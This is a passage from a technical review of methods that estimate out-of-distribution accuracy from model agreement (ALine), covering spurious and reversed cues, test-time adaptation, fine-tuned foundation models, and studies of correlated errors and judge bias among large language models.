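The evidence on Camelyon17 fits this explanation. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined ten networks of one architecture that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. The networks had similar ID accuracies but different OOD accuracies. Kim and colleagues trained only the final layer of networks with random feature layers and still got high ID and OOD accuracy, so there must be many ways to do well on this task. For iWildCam, the same kind of explanation is plausible but less well tested. A network can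 learn to associate a species with the vegetation in front of one camera, which helps only on new photos from that camera.

In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, the scatter comes from a term that depends on the direction of the shift and is zero only if that direction is orthogonal to the classifier's weights. When the stain changes and some classifiers depend on stain, this term differs between classifiers. With a slope of 0.8 on the probit scale, two classifiers with 95% ID accuracy would have OOD accuracies of 97% and 79% if their terms were +0.5 and −0.5.

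### Accuracy lines that slope downwards

A spurious cue is a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand, where a model may learn to classify any animal on grass as a cow. Relying on such a cue raises ID accuracy. If the cue is misleading on the OOD data, relying on it lowers OOD accuracy, and the accuracy line can slope downwards.

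Teney and colleagues looked for this pattern on Camelyon17. They froze all but the last layer of the ten networks and retrained that layer with ten random seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. They trained another 24,000 with a method that produces 24 classifiers at a time and penalizes them for depending on the same features. ID accuracy varied little among the first 1,000, but for nearly all ten networks, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The other 24,000 covered a wider range and showed the pattern clearly, with OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy to a peak and then falling.

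Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies had not reported the inverse pattern. Most of it comes from differences between epochs of the same run, and most studies compare finished networks. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse patterns disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. On five further datasets, they used standard training methods, with ten seeds each, recorded accuracy after every epoch, and found inverse patterns on four of the five, to different extents.

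The version of ALine that needs the least compute compares checkpoints of a single network. Baek and colleagues had good results with it on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, but those are mild shifts. On a shift like Camelyon17, the checkpoints' OOD accuracy could fall as their ID accuracy rises. Teney and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their study does not show whether agreement rates would have revealed this. They also say it is difficult to estimate how common such inverse patterns are, and some of those on Camelyon17 are visible only when the plot is enlarged.

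In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied when the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy changes from positive to negative. They first used a coloured version of MNIST, where the task was to decide whether a digit is less than 5 and colour matched the label more often in the training data than in the OOD data. They gave some of the training images false labels and trained small networks of widths from 16 to 2,048 until they fitted every label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were false, but OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose when many were.

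They repeated this on satellite images with about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet. They kept five classes and sampled the images so that 90% of the training set followed a fixed pairing of class and world region, which made the region a spurious cue. The label noise had a probability of 0.5. The results depended on three conditions:

| Spurious cue | False labels | Networks fit every training label | Relation of OOD to ID accuracy |
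|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | falling |
| yes | no | yes | rising |
| yes | yes | no | rising, but weaker |
| no | yes | not stated | almost none |

This happens because a network can't fit false labels with the features that determine the class. It has to memorize them with irrelevant features, so a shift in those features affects its answers. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 irrelevant features, and the shift moves each feature by 0.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, in the direction that lowers the classifier's score. The score then falls by 2.5 on average. If an input's score was positive and at most 1 before the shift, their bound implies that the answer flips with probability at least 98.9%. With 50 such features, the lower bound is only 22%.

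More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same rate of false labels contains more of them for the model to memorize. In simulations with 300 features, ID accuracy rose with the size of the training set, while OOD accuracy fell if 20% of the labels were false. These simulations are less convincing than the image experiments, because Sanyal and colleagues used each trained classifier's weights to compute a shift that would hurt it, whereas a real shift is the same for every model.

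Noise in half the labels is also far more than most users would accept. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) likewise finds that label noise makes standard training rely more on spurious cues. But training methods that resisted the noise in synthetic experiments did not reliably beat standard training on real benchmarks. Qiao and Low conjecture that the failure may be less pronounced in practice. Like Teney and colleagues, Sanyal and colleagues measured accuracy but not agreement.

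### Whether the benchmarks are too easy

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks rarely show downward lines because many lack the shifts that would produce them. A dataset can test whether models rely on spurious cues only if such reliance lowers OOD accuracy. When it does, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most leading benchmarks do have one, so Salaudeen and colleagues consider them unsuited to testing robustness to spurious cues. A later version of the paper recommends datasets built around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

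This argument about accuracy also affects the evidence for ALine. The agreement line worked on the shifts with a strong accuracy line, so ALine's good record may come from shifts on which spurious cues did little harm. The record is still useful, because a benchmark that can't test robustness to spurious cues may still represent the shifts that most users meet. How often harmful cues occur in practice is an open question.

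An accuracy line can also hide failures on part of the data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an optimization method to search standard OOD sets for subsets in which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the OOD set. Such a search will find some inverse patterns by chance, but they report that the images in the subsets also have a common meaning. A hospital's accuracy estimate could therefore be right for its patients as a whole but wrong for a recognizable group of them.

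### A cue that reverses

ALine does worst when every network relies on the same cue and the cue reverses. Suppose the training hospitals stained most tumour samples dark and most normal samples pale, so the shade matches the label on 96.4% of patches. Each network follows the shade except on a random 3.6% of patches, where it gives the other answer. Two networks disagree when exactly one of them departs from the shade, which happens on 2 × 0.036 × 0.964 ≈ 7% of patches, so they agree on 93%.

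A network is wrong when it follows a misleading shade or departs from a correct one. The total probability of these errors is also 7%, so its ID accuracy is 93%. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated, and the generalization disagreement equality holds exactly.

At the new hospital, the staining habits are reversed, so the shade matches the label on only 3.6% of patches. Each network still follows the shade on all but 3.6% of patches, so the networks still agree on 93%, but their accuracy is now 7%.

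Now take three networks of different quality, which depart from the shade on 1%, 3.6% and 8% of patches:

| Network | ID accuracy | ALine estimate | True OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 89.0% | 11.0% |

The agreement rate of every pair is the same at both hospitals, so the agreement points lie exactly on the diagonal, with an R² of 1. ALine-S and ALine-D therefore both predict that accuracy is the same at both hospitals, but the accuracies lie exactly on a line with a slope of −1. The Gaussian model gives the same result, since reversing the cue is equivalent to multiplying the class means by −1.

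Naive agreement would also estimate 93% for network 2. Confidence-based methods would do no better if the networks were as confident at the new hospital as at the old ones.

Reversals this complete are rare outside experiments, but researchers often build them to test training methods. In one version of coloured MNIST, colour has the opposite relation to the label in one of the three domains. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that the baseline methods did poorly on that domain and well on the other two. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated a similar task and raised the share of training examples in which the colour matches the label from 50% to 98%. Training accuracy rose towards 99%, while accuracy on the reversed data fell to 14%. A predictor that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. *An Empirical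 Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial cues to clinical data and found that models did worse than chance on reversed data only when the cue was extremely strong in the training data.

Agreement was not reported for any of these experiments. The closest measured case is Jiang and colleagues' test of photo-trained networks on cartoons, where the disagreement rate was far below the error rate.

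Real networks would not rely on a cue as uniformly as the invented ones. When shade and shape conflict, some networks would probably follow the shape on some patches, and agreement would fall. This would lower ALine's estimate, but only to the extent that the networks differ in their use of the cue.

### Adapting the networks to the new data

Kim and colleagues found that test-time adaptation, the updating of networks on unlabelled OOD data described earlier, can sometimes restore the missing lines. The simplest of their methods, BN_Adapt, changes the batch-normalization layers, which rescale each feature using averages recorded in training. It replaces those averages with ones from the OOD data.

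The four shifts with the weakest lines were Camelyon17, iWildCam, CIFAR-10 photos with Gaussian noise and ImageNet photos with shot noise, another kind of artificial graininess. Before adaptation, no R² on these shifts was above about 0.4. TENT produced the near-perfect fits already reported on Camelyon17 and the noisy CIFAR-10 photos, and raised R² sharply on the other two. Even after adaptation, accuracy on the ImageNet photos was about 40 points lower than on ID data, so the lines didn't become straight merely because the shift had become harmless.

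Kim and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical, to show that adaptation reduces the shift to little more than a change of scale in the last layer's features. Between clean and noisy CIFAR-10 photos, BN_Adapt raised the cosine similarity of the class means from 0.69 to 0.99 and that of the covariances from 0.75 to 0.97. The Gaussian model then predicted a slope of 0.751 for the accuracy line, and the fitted slope was 0.758.

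The table shows how this affects the estimates. The network error is the average share of OOD images that the networks misclassify. The other columns give the mean absolute error of each estimate, in percentage points. The corrupted photos cover 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity.

| OOD data | Networks | Network error | Naive agreement | ATC | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
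| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | unadapted | 31.4% | 5.45 | 8.31 | 6.02 | 5.87 |
| | TENT | 15.4% | 1.79 | 4.25 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | unadapted | 59.0% | 6.96 | 5.05 | 7.49 | 7.22 |
| | TENT | 41.1% | 2.65 | 6.60 | 1.64 | 0.88 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | unadapted | 80.4% | 9.06 | 3.95 | 6.00 | 5.95 |
| | BN_Adapt | 69.1% | 3.91 | 7.37 | 6.16 | 6.09 |
| | TENT | 56.6% | 7.48 | 5.98 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
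| Camelyon17 | unadapted | 34.1% | 11.95 | 14.91 | 12.88 | 13.46 |
| | TENT | 14.4% | 6.49 | 3.00 | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| iWildCam | unadapted | 50.3% | 3.00 | 7.12 | 3.53 | 2.82 |
| | TENT | 47.4% | 3.55 | 5.44 | 2.59 | 2.96 |

On Camelyon17, adaptation cut the error of the estimates from about 13 points to about 2 and more than halved the networks' own error rate. On the CIFAR-10 photos with Gaussian noise, ALine's error fell to 2.3 points from 12.0 or 10.8 (the paper gives both figures). Without adaptation, naive agreement gave more accurate estimates than both versions of ALine on three of the five datasets, so there is little reason to use the line when it doesn't fit.

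On corrupted ImageNet, the improvement was small. BN_Adapt left ALine's error unchanged at about 6 points, while the difference-of-confidences method had an error of 2.6 points on the same networks. TENT did not reduce ALine-D's error on iWildCam, which was already below 3 points, even though it made the lines much straighter.

Adaptation worked best on networks with batch normalization. Vision transformers use layer normalization, which does not store averages from training, and the method designed for them produced less consistent lines. T3A, which adapts only the final classifier, gave an R² of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement on the noisy CIFAR-10 photos. Kim and colleagues suspect that T3A leaves the features misaligned and regard networks without batch normalization as an open problem.

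A user has to be able to adapt the network, which a hospital usually can't do with a commercial product. The resulting estimate is of the adapted network's accuracy, not the original's.

Adaptation is also unlikely to correct a reversed cue. The result linking a change of scale to a straight line assumes a positive scale factor for the class means, and a reversal makes that factor negative. TENT adapts a network by making its predictions more confident, but a network that follows a reversed cue can already be confident.

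### What the goodness of fit can detect

When different networks rely on different features, agreement scatters along with accuracy, so a low R² for the agreement line is a good warning that the method may fail. R² was low on Camelyon17, iWildCam and the noisy CIFAR-10 photos. The method can also fail without a low R², since Lee and colleagues found linear disagreement without linear error in their regressions on real images. Nor does a low R² always mean that the estimates are bad, because those on iWildCam can be accurate even though the line fits badly.

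Evidence is missing on how agreement behaves when the accuracy line slopes downward. Networks that memorize the same false labels through different irrelevant features might disagree more under a shift, which would lower the R² or change the slope of the agreement line, but networks that all follow the same cue would not disagree more. Anyone who kept the predictions of Teney and colleagues' classifiers or Sanyal and colleagues' networks could settle the question for those cases by computing agreement rates, without training new models.

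When all the networks rely on a cue that reverses, their agreement rates do not reveal the failure, but one network that ignores the cue is enough to change this. Suppose nine networks follow the shade, as network 2 does, and a tenth gets 96.4% of patches right at both hospitals by looking at the nuclei. Its agreement with each of the others would be about 90% at the training hospitals and about 10% at the new one, while the other 36 pairs stayed at 93%. A plot of the pairs would show this gap, although the agreement rates alone would not show whether the tenth network or the other nine had failed. Networks of different architectures trained on the same images may not provide this variety, since Teney and colleagues note that such networks often behave similarly.

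Rosenfeld and Garg's critic could detect the reversal using only one network, if that network's features still encode the shape of the nuclei. A critic that classified every patch correctly by shape would disagree with network 2 on 7% of patches from the training hospitals and 93% from the new one. Without the margin for sampling error, their upper bound on the OOD error would then be 93%, which is the true error.

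Ten labelled images would also be enough to detect a collapse from 93% to 7% accuracy, although estimating accuracy to within five points takes hundreds. A network with 93% accuracy gets five or fewer of ten random images right only about 3 times in 10,000.

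## Tests on fine-tuned foundation models and language models

Baek and colleagues mostly compared networks trained on their task for tens to hundreds of epochs. Many users now start instead with a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and fine-tune it by training it briefly for their own task. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena and colleagues tested whether the agreement line still gives good estimates for such models.

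### Why light fine-tuning can leave models too alike

ALine works only if agreement between models falls along with their accuracy under a shift. Networks trained from scratch move far from their starting weights and can end up making quite different mistakes. Fine-tuned copies of one foundation model start from the same pretrained weights and change them very little, so on unfamiliar inputs they may behave like the pretrained model, make the same mistakes and continue to agree.

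Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned models in two ways. Linear probing freezes the pretrained model and trains only a new final layer, which turns the model's features into a score for each class. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, with a small learning rate. They then created variety among copies of one model in three ways, one at a time:

- each copy starts with a differently randomized final layer;
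- each copy sees the same training data in a different order;
- each copy trains on its own random subset of the data, usually 10%.

For images, they trained linear probes on CLIP features. For text, they fully fine-tuned 450 copies of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters (adjustable weights). One text task was the reading-comprehension task described earlier, with its shift from Wikipedia passages to other sources. The other was inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the inference models on the MNLI dataset and used SNLI as the OOD data.

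The table gives ALine-D's mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is the average error as a percentage of the true score.

| What differs between the copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 photos | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial final layer | **14.64** | **6.34** | **3.48** | **11.70** |
| Data order | 37.01 | 10.30 | 9.59 | 15.40 |
| Data subset | 35.85 | 16.21 | 13.94 | 15.50 |

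For a model with a true accuracy of 65% on the corrupted photos, a 37% error is 24 percentage points and a 14.64% error is about 10. Random final layers gave the lowest error on all four tests.

Jiang and colleagues had found a different result on ID data: networks with separate training sets disagreed at a rate closer to their error than did networks that differed only in their initial weights. Saxena and colleagues point out that this is a separate question from ALine, which depends on how agreement changes between two datasets. They also trained ResNet18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs and tested them on photos with artificial snow. All three sources of variety gave matching lines, so the choice of source seems to matter mainly when training is light.

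They offer no theory for the advantage of random final layers, but the mathematics of linear probes suggests one. Gradient descent changes a linear layer only by adding multiples of the training inputs' features. Without weight decay, the weights for one class after training are

$$w = w_0 + \sum_i c_i\,\phi(x_i),$$

where $w_0$ is the random start, $\phi(x_i)$ are the features of training input $i$, and training determines the numbers $c_i$. Any part of $w_0$ that is perpendicular to all the training features never changes, and in directions where those features are small it changes slowly. Two probes with different random starts therefore keep different weights in these directions. The difference hardly matters on ID images, but if a shift moves the features into these directions, the probes' answers diverge. Probes with the same start keep the same weights there and continue to agree.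 This would explain why agreement falls more with random starts, though not why it falls by the right amount.

The advantage is smaller outside linear probes of CLIP. When Saxena and colleagues fully fine-tuned CLIP and averaged over 19 corruptions of the CIFAR-10 photos, the error was 29.37% with random final layers and 33.57% with data subsets. Both are large, and data order was far worse, at 69.98%. For linear probes of GPT2-Medium on SNLI, data subsets were slightly better than random final layers (5.3% and 5.9%). On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, random final layers won clearly, with errors of 10 to 14% for ALine-S compared with 20% or more for the alternatives. (One entry for data subsets reads 3078%, which is probably 30.78% without its decimal point.)

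### A good fit on the wrong line

When the CLIP probes differed only in data order or data subset, their agreement rates still fell close to a line, but that line was much steeper than the accuracy line and lay near the diagonal, where OOD agreement equals ID agreement. The R² check therefore passes, but the estimate of OOD accuracy is too high.

Suppose a set of probes has 95% accuracy on clean photos and 70% on corrupted ones. If their agreement line is exactly the diagonal, ALine-S estimates 95% accuracy on the corrupted photos too. This is a milder form of the failure with the reversed cue, and it has a more ordinary cause. It can happen just because the models are too constrained to differ much, even if the photos don't mislead them in any special way.

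An agreement line near the diagonal can also predict OOD accuracy correctly. On questions about *New York Times* articles and newly collected Wikipedia passages, scores barely fell, and a varied set of models had accuracy and agreement lines close to the diagonal. Users therefore can't tell from a diagonal agreement line alone whether the shift is harmless or the models are too alike. Training a second set of copies with different random final layers would help distinguish these cases without OOD labels. The first set was too alike if the second set's line is clearly lower. If both lines are diagonal, the shift may be harmless, or all the copies may share a mistake inherited from the base model.

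### Eleven base models

A user can also get a varied set of models by fine-tuning different foundation models for the same task. This could cause the opposite problem, because models pretrained on different data might agree too little. Some pairs might also share more pretraining data than others, which would scatter the agreement rates.

Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned eleven language models: three sizes of OPT, four sizes of GPT2, a small GPT-Neo, Llama 2, and Alpaca and Vicuna, which are versions of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The models' accuracies fell on one line, and the agreement rates of the pairs, including pairs with different base models, fell on nearly the same line. By contrast, linear probes on CLIP and on other pretrained image networks can have different OOD accuracy at the same ID accuracy. Saxena and colleagues suspect that this difference may arise because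 the language models' pretraining data were more alike.

This result comes from eleven models that are small by 2026 standards. The largest had 7 billion parameters, while researchers now routinely test models with hundreds of billions. Three of the eleven are also closely related.

### Comparison with confidence methods

To compare ALine with competing methods on the text tasks, Saxena and colleagues combined both kinds of variety. The table shows the errors as a percentage of the true score, with the lowest in bold.

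| OOD data | Naive agreement | AC | DoC | ATC | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on Amazon reviews | 26.46 | 34.93 | 7.31 | 24.35 | 4.93 | **3.61** |
| Questions on Reddit posts | 26.56 | 30.94 | 9.18 | 19.06 | **3.48** | 3.61 |
| Questions on *New York Times* articles | 23.46 | 25.96 | 2.80 | 4.01 | 1.75 | **1.64** |
| Questions on new Wikipedia passages | 25.24 | 25.96 | 7.50 | **5.18** | 6.58 | 6.33 |
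| MNLI, different text genres | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 12.00 | **0.41** | 0.55 |
| SNLI | 2.50 | 3.80 | 8.40 | 6.30 | **2.10** | 2.90 |

The two versions of ALine did well throughout. According to the paper, the next best confidence method had an error up to 20% higher on question answering. Its table supports this for ATC, but DoC was never more than about six points behind ALine. On the inference tasks, naive agreement was nearly as good as ALine, so the correction for the ID gap added little.

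Unlike ALine, the confidence methods have to be adapted for question answering. They estimate the share of right answers and have no obvious version for the F1 score, so the comparison uses exact match, which counts an answer as right only if its first and last words are both in the right place. A model's confidence is then the product of its probabilities for those two positions.

One of the two ALine versions had the lowest error on 13 of the 16 image and text shifts. The exceptions were the new Wikipedia passages, corrupted ImageNet photos and ImageNet-V2, where ATC's error was 3.02% and ALine's about 8.4%. ALine-D's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true scores on the Amazon and Reddit questions, compared with 0.64 and 0.79 for the projection norm.

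These figures leave out the twelve shifts that failed the R² check. On ten of them, all corrupted photos, ATC was more accurate than both versions of ALine. The gap was largest on four ImageNet corruptions, where ATC's errors were 13 to 17% and ALine's were 47 to 74%. ALine was better on iWildCam, and ATC and ALine-S tied on Camelyon17. Users could therefore switch to ATC when the agreement line fits badly, but its errors of 21 to 43% on the corrupted CIFAR photos would still be too large for most purposes.

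### Prompted models and generated answers

People often prompt a language model without fine-tuning it, and when the prompt contains no solved examples, the model works zero-shot. Saxena and colleagues tested this with copies of OLMo-7B from different stages of pretraining. The copies' zero-shot scores on ID and OOD questions were only weakly correlated, and so were their agreement rates. The weak correlation in agreement would at least have warned a user not to rely on it to predict OOD accuracy. But the copies came from one pretraining run, so the test does not show how finished models from different developers would behave.

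A few labelled examples may be enough to restore agreement-on-the-line. Linear probes of CLIP with randomly initialised final layers, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images per class, had matching accuracy and agreement lines.

The question-answering models above pick an answer out of a passage. In an appendix, Saxena and colleagues trained GPT2 to write the answer itself, word by word, with a technique called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Random starting values for the added weights took the place of random final layers. All three sources of variety now gave matching lines, with similar errors for ALine-S:

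| What differs between the copies | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | New Wikipedia passages | *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial added weights | 13.93 | 6.60 | 4.88 | 5.06 |
| Data order | 12.05 | 6.57 | 5.91 | 5.41 |
| Data subset | 16.43 | 10.08 | 7.47 | 8.32 |

Their explanation is that a model choosing among all possible words has many more ways to differ than one choosing a position in a passage. The training settings may also have contributed. The learning rate was $10^{-4}$ here but $2 \times 10^{-7}$ when they fine-tuned GPT2-Medium to pick answers out of a passage, although the two rates apply to different sets of weights.

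The errors on Amazon reviews are only about 3 to 3.5 points of F1, which implies true scores of around 25 out of 100, so these are weak models. The lines also matched across several base models from the GPT and OPT families. The study did not cover longer texts, where it is hard to decide whether two answers agree.

### How often language models share wrong answers

The variety among large prompted models depends mostly on their developers, and several studies have measured how much of it there is.

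Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

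All pairs of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM shared wrong answers more often than they would by random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more, even after allowing for company and architecture. On HELM, the fitted regression implies a rate of 60% for an average pair from different companies and 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The corresponding rates on Hugging Face are 40% and 45%. Some of this sharing could come from errors in the answer key, since good models would agree on the right answer to a mislabelled question and both be marked wrong.

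The rate helps to show when agreement overstates accuracy. Suppose two models have the same accuracy $a$, both are wrong on a share $b$ of the questions, and on a fraction $s$ of those they give the same wrong answer. They are both right on $2a - 1 + b$ of the questions, so

$$\mathrm{Agr} = 2a - 1 + b\,(1+s).$$

If two models each have accuracy $a$, both get a fraction $b$ of the questions wrong, and give the same wrong answer on a fraction $s$ of those, their agreement exceeds their accuracy when $b > (1-a)/(1+s)$. If they guess randomly among three wrong options, this requires more than 75% of their mistakes to be on the same questions. At the average rate on HELM, $s = 0.6$, it requires more than 62.5%. For example, two models with 80% accuracy that make 80% of their mistakes on the same questions would agree on 81% of all questions under random guessing and on 86% at the HELM rate.

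Individual pairs can be much worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, that were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers know of no public link between the two. The models agreed on more than 99.87% of all the questions, but neither can have been more than about 78% accurate, so naive agreement would overstate their accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

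They also studied the common practice of using a strong model as a judge, whose own answers serve as the answer key for other models. A model's judged accuracy is then its agreement rate with the judge, and

$$\text{judged} - \text{true accuracy} = P[\text{same wrong answer}] - P[\text{model right, judge wrong}].$$

For a model weaker than the judge, the last term is usually small, and shared mistakes raise the model's score. A model stronger than the judge loses credit when it is right and the judge is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues found both effects, and scores were inflated most for models from the judge's family.

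Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement $c_{exp}$ that independent models of the same accuracy would reach from the observed agreement $c_{obs}$:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

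Two models with 80% accuracy on ten-option questions would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/9 ≈ 64.4% of questions if their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.30. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of their top answers. Computing CAPA requires labels because $c_{exp}$ depends on accuracy.

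Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. On two hard benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, similarity rose with accuracy, most clearly among models trained to follow instructions. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure, but both studies used Hugging Face leaderboard results, so their evidence overlaps. The trend is a problem for any method that treats agreement between strong models as a sign that they are right.

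Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

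### Agreement among current models

Agreement can still follow accuracy closely over a whole dataset when models make different mistakes. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tests three current models (DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5-Turbo and Qwen3.5-Plus) on inferring people's ethnicity from their names, with all three classifying the same people in each of eight settings. Across the settings, the models' agreement had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy and an ordinary correlation of 0.94. The paper recommends the agreement rate as an early, cheap check of whether the method will work for a new population. Estimating accuracy from the agreement rate would require fitting a line on labelled settings, and eight settings of one task are few to rely on.

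In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), the task was to say which way the symbols on an eye chart point. Four models in different modes made eight combinations. The majority answer over all of them served as the answer key, and each combination's agreement with it was close to its true accuracy:

| Combination | Agreement with the majority | Accuracy |
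|---|---|---|
| GPT, fast mode | 97.2% | 97.0% |
| Grok, fast mode | 67.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemini, fast mode | 44.2% | 43.0% |

The correlation across all eight was 0.998. The models did not agree especially often, and their answers differed enough for the majority to be right on most charts. On one chart, where every symbol pointed right, the majority was instead correct because the models tended to answer "right" anyway. If every symbol had pointed left, the same tendency could have made the majority wrong.

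A shared tendency of this kind caused trouble in *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), where three language models classified students' difficulties in 100 items of mathematics tutoring dialogue. Between pairs of models, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.755 to 0.781, which researchers conventionally call substantial. Between each model and the consensus of human raters, it was only 0.524 to 0.597. The models agreed more with each other because they tended to err in the same direction, and this agreement made them look much better than they were. The human standard is itself uncertain, though. The two raters had a kappa of about 0.59 with each other before they settled their differences, so the best model matched the consensus about as well as the raters had matched each other.

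### One model's agreement with itself

*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) compares two answers from the same model, so it does not need several models at prediction time. For a question such as "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", the model first answers the whole question directly. It then answers the first part (who was president at the time) and uses that answer to fill in and answer the second part. The score measures how well the direct answer matches the step-by-step one. This takes three calls to the model.

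They tested twelve models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on four datasets of such questions. The models' average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.86 to 0.94 across the datasets. They predicted each model's accuracy from its score, using a line fitted to the scores and accuracies of the other eleven. The average error was 3.0 points, ranging from 2.1 to 4.7 across datasets. The error was 4.6 points when they instead used how often ten sampled answers from one model matched each other.

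Bottman and colleagues call this estimator label-free, but it avoids labels only for the twelfth model. Fitting the line requires labels to measure the accuracies of the other eleven on the same dataset, a limitation it shares with the accuracy line. The method would save labels only if a line fitted on one labelled dataset also held on an unlabelled one. It also requires someone to break each question into parts, which human annotators did for these twelve models. The tests did not include the largest commercial models.

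Disagreement can also help find individual wrong answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) use a second model to calculate how improbable the words in the first model's answer are. On MMLU exam questions, this signal ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for chance. The accuracy gap between the two models made no clear difference on these questions, and models of the same size from different families could be used to check each other. This suggests that, for such questions, using a different kind of model matters more than using a stronger one, though the seven models tested had at most 8 billion parameters.

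### From labelled easy questions to unlabelled hard ones

Someone could apply ALine to a group of language models by using labelled easy questions as ID data and unlabelled hard questions as OOD data. None of the studies above tests this, but together they indicate what it would require.

The models' accuracies on the two sets would have to lie on a line. The OLMo-7B result shows that this can fail for models without fine-tuning, although a poor fit in the agreement rates might give a warning.

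When both models are wrong, how often they give the same wrong answer would also have to change little between the easy and the hard questions. ALine already corrects for shared mistakes on the labelled set, but not for an increase that the line doesn't capture. For example, two models might each be right on 90% of the easy questions and agree on 88%. On the hard questions, each might be right on 61%, with both wrong on 26%. If they give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on 57% of the hard questions, and ALine-D with a slope of 1 correctly estimates their accuracy at 61%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on 64%, and the estimate rises to 68%.

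Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models increased only slightly on harder questions, which is mildly encouraging. But the harder and easier questions came from the same benchmarks, and the gap in difficulty may be much larger for questions that experts struggle to label, where people most want an estimate of accuracy.

The easy questions can't be too easy either. If a model is right on 98% of 200 labelled questions, the standard error of its accuracy is about one point. On the probit scale, the step from 98% to 99% is 0.27. With a slope of 1, that step raises an estimate of 60% on the hard questions to 70%. Estimates are therefore very imprecise for models with nearly perfect accuracy on the easy set, and their accuracies there would be too close together to determine a line.

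*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that success on labelled tasks is a weak guide to success on unlabelled ones. It tested language models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets of tabular records, such as surveys and medical data. Each dataset had several tasks, each with a different column to predict. For GPT-4o-mini, 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets and 81% was between tasks on the same dataset, so good performance on some columns is little help in predicting performance on another.

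Part of this variation exists because some columns are harder for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided the model's performance by that of a conventional model trained on labelled data, the share of variation between datasets rose to 53%. This adjustment removes much of the difficulty, but it requires labels for that same task.
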